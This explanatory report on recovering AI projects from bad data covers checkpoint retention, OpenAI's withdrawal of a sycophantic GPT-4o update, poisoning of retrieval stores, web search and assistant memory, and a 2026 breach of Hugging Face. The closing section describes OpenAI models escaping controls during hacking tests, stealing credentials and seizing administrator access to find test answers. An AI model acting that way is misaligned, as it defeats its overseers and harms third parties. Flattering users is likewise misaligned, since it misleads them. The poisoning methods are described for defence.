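*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) credits this formula to a 1974 paper by Young. If a checkpoint takes two minutes to save and unexpected interruptions are 186 minutes apart, as at Meta, T is √744, or about 27 minutes.

| Time between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.0% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
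| 27 minutes | 7.4% | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| 60 minutes | 3.3% | 16.1% | 19.5% |

The two-minute saving time is only an example. Meta reported that it spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so if the formula holds, each save must have delayed training by less than about a minute. The formula assumes that failures are random and that saving takes much less time than the average gap between failures.

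### How long to keep checkpoints

The formula also assumes that the team notices each failure immediately. This is reasonable for a crash, but a silent fault can damage several checkpoints before anyone notices it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) showed that the detection delay doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints, because a late discovery adds the same extra time however often the team saves. The delay does affect how many checkpoints the team has to keep.

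In one example from Aupy and colleagues, a supercomputer has an error every 8.76 hours on average, detects it about 17 minutes later, and keeps only its last three checkpoints. If saving a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes, and the chance of having no clean checkpoint at some point in ten days of work is 1 in 2,617. If faster storage cuts the saving time to one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes. The three checkpoints then cover a much shorter period, so the risk rises to 1 in 2. By their formula, keeping eight checkpoints would reduce it to less than 1 in 10,000.

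As with backups of data, a project therefore has to keep some checkpoints for longer than its longest plausible detection delay. If it keeps every checkpoint until then, the number it needs is

detection delay / time between checkpoints, rounded up, + 1

The extra checkpoint is necessary because a fault may occur just before a save. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes the simplest case, where two checkpoints are enough if the delay in detecting the fault is no longer than one interval. With 27 minutes between checkpoints, a six-hour delay requires 15 checkpoints and a week's delay requires 375. The parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model alone take up 758 gigabytes, so 375 copies would fill about 284 terabytes.

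Older checkpoints can be further apart. For example, a team could keep every checkpoint for a day and then one a day for a month, for a total of about 85 checkpoints. If it discovered a fault ten days late, it would lose up to a day more work than if it had kept them all, but it wouldn't have to restart training from the beginning.

The K2-Horizon team follows a similar plan. It saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps and later deletes most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. It also copies completed checkpoints to a separate cloud store. The longest rollback for its largest model was 4,217 steps, but its 7-billion-parameter model once had to go back 22,124 steps, or more than 88 normal checkpoint intervals. The team's report doesn't attribute these rollbacks to hardware, but a team that kept only its ten latest checkpoints could not have made them.

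A team can have plenty of checkpoints and not know which are clean, because, as *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) points out, it is often impossible to know when a silent error occurred. Aupy and colleagues recommend verifying the state of the computation just before saving some of the checkpoints, so that at least one is always known to be good. A team that can replay its training exactly could do this by repeating a few recent steps on other machines, although this would check only those steps. Teams should also record which machines were used in the run and when, because if a GPU proves faulty, any checkpoint from before it joined is free of its errors.

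Ordinary tests on saved checkpoints can also reveal problems that the loss does not show. During training of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on one general-knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next one tested. The loss did not spike, and the report gives no cause. A team that chose its restore points by the loss alone might have picked the low-scoring checkpoint.

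If a team discovers corruption months late, returning to an earlier checkpoint may not be worth it. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues trained on faulty machines worked about as well as those trained on healthy machines. Hardware faults have no particular target, so a model that passes a wide range of tests is probably fit to use, especially if its scores match those of an earlier checkpoint. The same results would be much weaker evidence after poisoning, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor.

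## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A developer may have to withdraw a model even when nothing is wrong with its data or machines. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong, angry or about to do something rash. No attacker had altered the training data. As far as OpenAI could tell, the problem came partly from how it had trained the model on users' ratings.

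### How ratings become training data

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, explains how these ratings can affect a model. After training on general text and examples of ideal answers, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to a prompt, and the training program scores them and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

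The result depends on the weight of each signal. In a simplified version with two signals and a weight w for user approval,

total reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores higher overall when w is 0.1, by 0.77 to 0.63. When w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever w exceeds one third, even though the individual ratings haven't changed.

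A feedback log is therefore a data risk even if every rating in it is sincere, because it records users' approval, which is not a measure of quality. The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter submitted false reports, which Google could in principle find and remove. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery is truthfully reporting that they liked it. The log's hash will match, its provenance record will lead to a real customer, and a search for unusual entries will find nothing.

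Users can also steer a chatbot on purpose. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, learned from its conversations there. Hershkovitz writes that within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, it was posting racist statements and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but never disclosed the vulnerability, so outsiders can't tell how much of Tay's abusive output was learned. Blocking hostile accounts might have protected Tay but would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the misleading ratings came from satisfied customers.

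### What OpenAI changed

Since May 2024, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each combining many small changes that it had tested separately. The April update changed the use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

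The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. It also reports that OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so the update may have changed their role rather than introduced them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices.

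Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They also report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither post-mortem describes retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

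### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions.

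These results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which largely reflect the same approval that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well. The offline evaluations were more independent, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models already discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

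OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning as well as the testers' vague unease. In both accounts, OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' judgement, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

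The team could have turned the testers' impression into a measurement by having reviewers compare a few hundred answers that the old and new versions gave to users who were plainly mistaken. This would have taken days at most.

### Three days to detection, one day to roll back

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous version, called GG internally |
| Thursday 24 April | Release of HH begins |
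| Friday 25 April | Release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | First post-mortem |
| Friday 2 May | Second post-mortem |

Users noticed the problem almost immediately. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised nearly any idea and even supported delusions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

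As an interim fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. This could be done in hours without any training. The new instructions reduced the harm overnight, but the sycophantic parameters remained in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers safety tests of a later model, notes that system prompts affect answers less than changes in training do.

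The rollback was fast because OpenAI still had GG and knew it could handle ChatGPT's traffic, since it had served the same users a few days earlier. OpenAI also ran the model on its own servers, so it could switch everyone to GG without asking them to do anything. LAION and the publishers of Stable Diffusion could not replace copies that people had already downloaded. The switch still took a day because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. A training checkpoint on a backup disk would have taken longer to deploy, since engineers would first have had to finish and test the model.

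### What the rollback left unsolved

GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The detection delay was therefore about three days for HH, but at least a month for the wider problem.

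Later measurements give some idea of how much sycophancy remained. In early A/B tests in 2025, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less often in GPT-5's main model than in the most recent GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less often among paying users. These are the company's own preliminary figures, and they don't show how common the behaviour was in either model. Because the latest version from before an incident may have the same fault, a project should keep more than one old version and test each before restoring it.

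The rollback also left the feedback log and the reward weights unchanged, so the flattery could have returned if OpenAI had trained its next update the same way. The log now also contained conversations with HH. Because OpenAI trains models partly on example answers written by existing models, a later model could reproduce a withdrawn model's behavior. A project that reuses its chatbot's answers should record which version wrote each one, so that it can exclude answers from withdrawn versions.

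Correcting the ratings may not be enough. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three open families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model family and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

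This doesn't rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause in OpenAI's case. The experiment didn't use live ratings from a commercial chatbot, and it can't explain why GPT-4o became so much more sycophantic between two updates. It does suggest that removing the new signal would return a model to its earlier level of sycophancy without eliminating it. A project that wants to reduce sycophancy further also has to examine its example answers.

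### Did the promised changes work?

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback and to change how it approves releases. Two later system cards provide some evidence on the release process. One is for GPT-5, and the other, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | The GPT-5 card gives results, but the August 2026 card has no section on it |
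| Announce even small updates, with known limitations | The August 2026 card describes a routine update and includes results that got worse |
| Let behaviour problems block a release even if A/B tests look good | OpenAI released the August 2026 update despite a significantly worse result on self-harm |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test | OpenAI promised this only for "some cases" |

The missing section doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped testing for sycophancy, but outsiders can no longer follow the results. GPT-5 scored 0.052 on the offline test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. If both scores came from the same method, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that the method detects. The fall in sycophancy in live traffic is better evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*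 reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% in the previous version to 9.9%. OpenAI released the update because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the difference. This decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because the simulations are deliberately difficult and their rates don't describe ordinary use, and because the live trials this time counted harmful answers instead of how much people liked them. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's commitment to block releases on indirect warnings even when live results look good. Live trials can also easily miss rare failures.

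The commercial pressure also remained. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo in October 2025 that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal is a reason not to base release decisions mainly on usage figures, though the memo isn't evidence that OpenAI trained its models to increase usage.

### Who may withdraw a model, and when

GPT-4o's failure happened because OpenAI had chosen a poor signal and given it too much weight. It was not poisoning, because nobody meant to harm the model, or data corruption, because the log recorded the ratings correctly. There is also no sign that drift caused it. Somebody could reasonably call this a product design error and leave it out of a data plan. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the second post-mortem to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the chatbot's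 personality.

The repair does depend on the cause. With no intruder to find and no set of false entries to delete, the team has to change the weights and add the missing test. Until then, it needs what it would need after an attack: an earlier version ready to serve, a stated condition for withdrawing the new one, and a person with the authority to order the withdrawal. OpenAI had the earlier version, but its post-mortems don't mention a condition agreed in advance or identify who made the decision.

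A useful condition is one where two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the release has met it. Suppose the company with the office-policy chatbot knows that its current version endorses 2% of the false statements that staff make to it. On the first day after each release, reviewers read 200 answers to such statements, and the company withdraws the new version if it endorsed ten or more. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the chance of withdrawing it by mistake is less than 1%. If its rate has risen to 8%, the chance of withdrawing it is about 96%. The company should also allow withdrawal for serious faults that it hadn't planned to measure, or it will repeat OpenAI's mistake of trusting only its existing measurements.

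The person who orders a withdrawal should not be someone whose performance the company judges by usage. They need a deputy, because a model may have to be withdrawn outside office hours, and OpenAI made its decision on a Sunday. They also need to know in advance which improvements the company is willing to lose, since GG stayed in service because of that question.

Users may want a withdrawn model back. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored access for paying customers after complaints. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, while The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had also struggled to contain its potential for harm. A data plan should state who can reverse a withdrawal and what evidence they need. Popularity alone should not be enough if the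 model was withdrawn because users liked it too much.

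## Poisoned documents in retrieval stores and web search

A retrieval store is easier to poison than a model, but also easier to repair. When a chatbot gives false answers because of a document it reads, the project can remove the document and keep the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had to replace GPT-4o because its flattery came from the model's parameters.

### How a chatbot finds the documents it reads

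In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first splits the stored documents into short passages, computes an embedding for each one (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and saves the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages. Web search works similarly, except that a search engine chooses the pages.

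A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "How much holiday do staff get?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the holiday policy has (0.9, 0.4) and the parking rules have (0.1, 0.9). The holiday policy scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the parking rules score 0.62, so the program ranks the holiday policy first.

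An attacker's document therefore has to match the question closely enough for the program to fetch it, and it has to persuade the model to give the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested texts designed to do only one of these. Texts that matched the question but offered no answer reached the model almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. When the texts stated the false answer but were not specially designed to match the question, the model gave the attacker's answer to 69% of questions.

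### Five false texts among millions

Zou and colleagues then wrote texts that met both conditions. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, picked a wrong answer for each question, and added five short texts per question to the store. Their simulated attacker could not read the store or use the model. The table shows the results for PaLM 2, a Google model.

| Collection | Texts in the store | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after rewording the question |
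|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 79% |

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest store. The size of the store makes little difference because the false texts only have to outrank passages on the same subject. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on at least 94% of questions.

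The team tried four defences. One reworded each question before searching. Another removed exact duplicates, which had no effect because the five texts differed. A third, a filter for unnatural writing, could not separate the false texts from genuine ones because a language model had written the false ones fluently. The fourth gave the model 50 passages instead of five, so that at most a tenth were false, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

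That last result is probably a better guide to the danger than the 99%. In the main experiment, the model read five passages and the attacker supplied five false ones, so often all the passages it read were false. A large public store usually has several good passages on a subject, but a company's store may contain only one document about parking, which an attacker could easily outnumber with false ones.

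Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the attack. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the program fetched a false text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### Tests on newer models

*PoisonedRAG* appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a security conference in 2025, and other researchers have since reused its texts. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models ten candidate passages, five of them false. The older Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer to 77–87% of questions, depending on the collection, while GPT-4o did so for 23–40%.

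*GuardRAG* also describes a filter that groups passages with similar meanings and removes the most suspicious group. This reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 8% or less. But the filter never removes a group of fewer than three passages, so it would miss a single altered policy document. It also removes legitimate passages that repeat one another in different words. Adding such passages to a clean store lowered accuracy from 90% to 72%. A company whose departments restate the same rules should test the filter on its own documents before using it.

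Many commercial systems also use a second program to re-rank the passages before the model reads them. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many published attacks become much weaker when a system splits documents and re-ranks the pieces. But they designed an attack that still works after both steps, so the two steps alone are not a reliable defence.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement, which covers web search. The researchers gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the ten search results with invented pages promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it. The attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and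 averaged 13.4%.

The success rate also depended on the type of attack. One page that looked like an institution's succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average, three apparently independent pages in 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another in 37.2%. Adding different sources helped the attacker, but repeating the same source did not. The NSA's test of whether a claim appears on many websites would therefore offer little protection here too.

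Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got the pages into the search results, so their rates cover only the second condition. Real attacks would fail more often. However, some attacks they counted as failures still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's product. The 0% score may also have a drawback, since in a separate test Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate software framework, in eight of ten cases with no attack.

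Models do worse when they have no prior knowledge to compare with the documents. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with more than 15,000 articles about people and companies that don't exist. One false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model rarely searched further, although it could search for and read an unlimited number of true articles. A company's internal rules are like these invented worlds, since the model's only information about them comes from the retrieval store.

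### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked sites that many Wikipedia articles cite. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The sites only republish posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the company that French investigators had linked to the network. The German broadcaster DW reports that some of the sites have only about 1,000 visitors a month, which is one reason analysts suspect the sites are aimed at chatbots.

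Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, the chatbots refuted the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. Seven months later, an academic audit by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often.

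| | NewsGuard | Academic audit |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025, from tests on 22 April |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | Three prompts for each of 15 false stories | 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, five on very specific claims, three on widely debunked ones |
| Answers | 450 | 416, including repeats in two countries |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Cited a Pravda site | Not measured in this figure | 8% |

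Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These choices could explain much of the gap, as could the different mix of chatbots. The companies may also have corrected some answers in the seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues is also limited, because its 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, all in English and all submitted on one day.

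The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard describes deliberate "grooming" of chatbots, while the audit attributes the problem to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. In the audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites. Of these, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 came from the other very specific prompts, and none came from the prompts about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim.

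This pattern is good evidence that missing sources matter, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles is most likely to reach the top of search results on subjects nobody else has written about, so a successful attack through search would produce the same pattern. Lawfare argues that both things happen, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a data void on purpose. The audit is stronger evidence against the idea that the claims have entered the models through training, because they should then also appear in answers on well-covered subjects.

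Later tests show that the rate depends on the questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on contested subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. In July 2026 the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different sanctioned Russian outlet. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, and another 31% used them without naming their origin. None of these studies measured how often ordinary users ask such questions, so neither 5% nor 70% describes everyday use.

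Leaked documents provide better evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. They show what the contractor wanted to do, and perhaps what it wanted to sell to clients, but not whether the plans worked.

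A project that uses web search needs much the same precautions under either explanation. It should find out which of its users' questions have few reliable sources. For those questions, the chatbot should either say that reliable sources are scarce or search only approved sites.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Ordinary companies use similar methods to advertise. Many AI assistants save facts about a user and consult them in later conversations, so their memory works like a small personal retrieval store. In February 2026 Microsoft described web buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that also tried to make the assistant remember the company behind the page as a trusted source. If a user clicked one to summarise an article and asked for software advice weeks later, the assistant might recommend that company with no sign of where the recommendation came from.

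Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different versions from 31 legitimate companies, including health and financial businesses. The count covers only attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

The user has to look for a planted memory in the assistant's settings and delete it. An employer can help by searching its email and web records for such links and telling the people who clicked. Microsoft's sample searches cover a week of records, or up to 30 days, but a saved memory can last much longer, so staff should check their assistants' saved memories even if the search finds nothing.

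Reports from China describe a similar trade. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an April 2026 entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert industry that feeds false data to AI models and leads them to give consumers misleading recommendations. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and gives no figures, so it is evidence that people in China are reporting the problem, but not of the trade's size or effectiveness.

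### Cleaning a retrieval store

Suppose on 1 June somebody uploads a false payments policy to the store behind the company's office-policy chatbot. The document gives staff the wrong phone number for confirming a supplier's new bank details. An accountant notices on 11 June.

The company first saves a copy of the store as evidence, then withdraws the source. It disables the account that uploaded the document and pauses automatic imports, because the next import could put the document back. With web search, it would block the site instead. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Such a list would help but never be complete. Nelly P. counts 88 sites in the Pravda network, while Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives about 150. The same claims can also reach a chatbot through Wikipedia, which few people would block, because some of its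 articles cite these sites.

Next, the team deletes all the document's passages from the index, of which there may be dozens, along with any summaries or translations. It should also remove everything else from the same account until somebody has reviewed it. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, attacks succeeded more often when more of the five retrieved passages were false, so an attacker has good reason to upload several false texts.

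Sometimes the team has a wrong answer but doesn't know which document caused it. If the chatbot logs the passages it reads, the team may have only five to check. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method for finding the exact characters in a passage that were poisoned, which could help with long documents that are mostly genuine.

Deleting entries removes only the bad documents the team has found, so the third step is to rebuild the index from verified originals. The team compares the hash of each original with the one recorded when the responsible department approved it, then computes new embeddings for the files that match. The comparison would catch a changed number in a genuine policy, but not a false policy that a department had approved by mistake. Restoring the store from 31 May would be quicker, but the company would have to redo ten days of genuine updates.

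The team then clears caches and saved memories. Many services save money by storing answers to common questions, and a cached answer would still contain the false phone number after the rebuild. An assistant may also have stored the number in a user's saved memories. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that poisoned documents and memories can persist across questions and sessions. Shah and Ozgur removed the false article from the index after every run of their experiment so that it couldn't affect the next run.

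The fifth step is to find the answers that relied on the document. If the company logs each question with its answer, the user and the passages fetched, it can search the log for the deleted passages. Suppose the chatbot gave 4,000 answers between 1 and 11 June, and fetched a passage from the false policy for 36 of them. The passage may not have affected every answer, so the team asks the 36 questions again with the clean store and compares the answers. If nine have changed in substance, the people who received those nine are the most urgent to contact. A company without such a log might have to warn everyone who used the chatbot during that period.

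Finally, the company sends these people the correct number and asks whether they called the false one, changed any bank details or passed the answer on. An employee who copied the false number into a team guide may have created another bad document, which the next import could add to the store. The team should therefore search the whole store for the false number.

All this may take several days. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will happen and to prepare procedures for working with uncertain information. A simple procedure for this chatbot would be to return only links to approved policies until the company rebuilds the index.

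### When the model needs retraining

Reading a document doesn't change a model's parameters. Zou and colleagues changed no training data, and their attack worked only while the false texts were in the store. Once the company removes the false policy and everything derived from it, the same model can give the right phone number immediately.

The exception is a project that trains on its chatbot's answers. An employee who didn't know the number was false might have given an answer a thumbs-up, and the company might then have added that answer to its fine-tuning data. The team should exclude the 36 answers from future training and use the provenance record to check whether any model has already trained on them. Cleaning the store won't repair a model that has.

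False claims from public websites can reach a model through both search and its training data. The team can check for this by asking the affected questions with retrieval switched off. If the model still gives the false answer, the retrieval store isn't the only source of the problem.

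## The malicious dataset that opened Hugging Face's systems in July 2026

The poisoned data described so far did harm through a model that trained on it or read it. A dataset can also harm the computer that opens it, before any model learns from it. In July 2026 an intruder used such a dataset to get into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the platform where many projects download models and data.

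### Why opening a file can run code

A plain text table contains only values, but some other formats can also contain instructions. Python, the programming language most AI projects use, has a format called pickle, which saves an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it. One of those steps can be any command the file's author chooses. Whoever opens the file with the standard loader runs that command with their own permissions. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for training models, has long used pickle for its model files.

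Some datasets and models also come with their own loading code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in a model's code. While a company fine-tunes the model on its own machines, the code searches the training data for secrets and alters the training so that a trigger can extract them from the finished model. The downloaded parameters are harmless, so a company that inspected only those would find nothing wrong.

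| What the project loads | Riskier choice | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Pickle files, or a loading script from the dataset's author | CSV, JSON Lines or Parquet files |
| Model parameters | Pickle-based PyTorch files | The safetensors format, which holds only numbers and a short description of them |
| Older PyTorch files that nobody has converted | Loading everything in the file | The setting `weights_only=True` |
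| Model code | Code downloaded with the model | Code from an established library, with `trust_remote_code` switched off |

If a project can't avoid downloaded code, an engineer should read it and pin the exact version, so that the author can't later change what the project runs.

These choices reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the program that reads a safe format can have faults. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code in versions before 2.6 even with `weights_only=True`. A project should therefore open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine that has no passwords and no network access. It can convert the data to a plain format there, copy out only the converted files and then erase the machine.

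### From one dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face's machines automatically process datasets uploaded by strangers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in this processing and ran code on one of the machines. The intruder then collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and used them to reach several internal clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

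Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but not whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

The companies' first accounts seemed to conflict. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that Hugging Face's account began with a malicious dataset, while OpenAI's involved stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. A technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how these fit together. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all with permission to upload or change files. Agents used exposed credentials like these to get onto the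 platform, then used malicious datasets to get into the machines behind it.

The report also corrects a detail about one of the two weaknesses. It made a processing machine return some of its own files, including credentials, but did not at first let the agents run commands. A team that worries only about files containing code could miss this kind of attack.

The agents eventually ran code on 41 processing machines. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first machine, they had administrator-level access in more than one cluster. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data.

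### Closing the entry path, rebuilding and replacing credentials

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The disclosure doesn't give the order of these steps, but the order matters. If a company replaces its credentials while the intruder still controls a machine, the intruder can steal the new ones. If it rebuilds a machine before closing the weakness that let the intruder in, the same dataset can compromise the machine again.

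Rebuilding a machine means erasing it and reinstalling everything from a trusted copy. This is safer than deleting the malicious files that were found, since an intruder with full control of a machine can hide others. Cloud machines usually start from a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A company should check these images before rebuilding from them, or it may reinstall the intruder's changes.

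Credentials take longer to replace because they are in so many places. According to OpenAI, the agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud services, its code repositories and its staff messaging platform. An intruder who can read staff messages may learn the responders' plans, so the data plan should name another way for them to talk. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that one shared credential carried full administrator rights. Sharing makes recovery harder because every system that uses the credential needs the new one at the same time, and the logs may not show which system used the old one.

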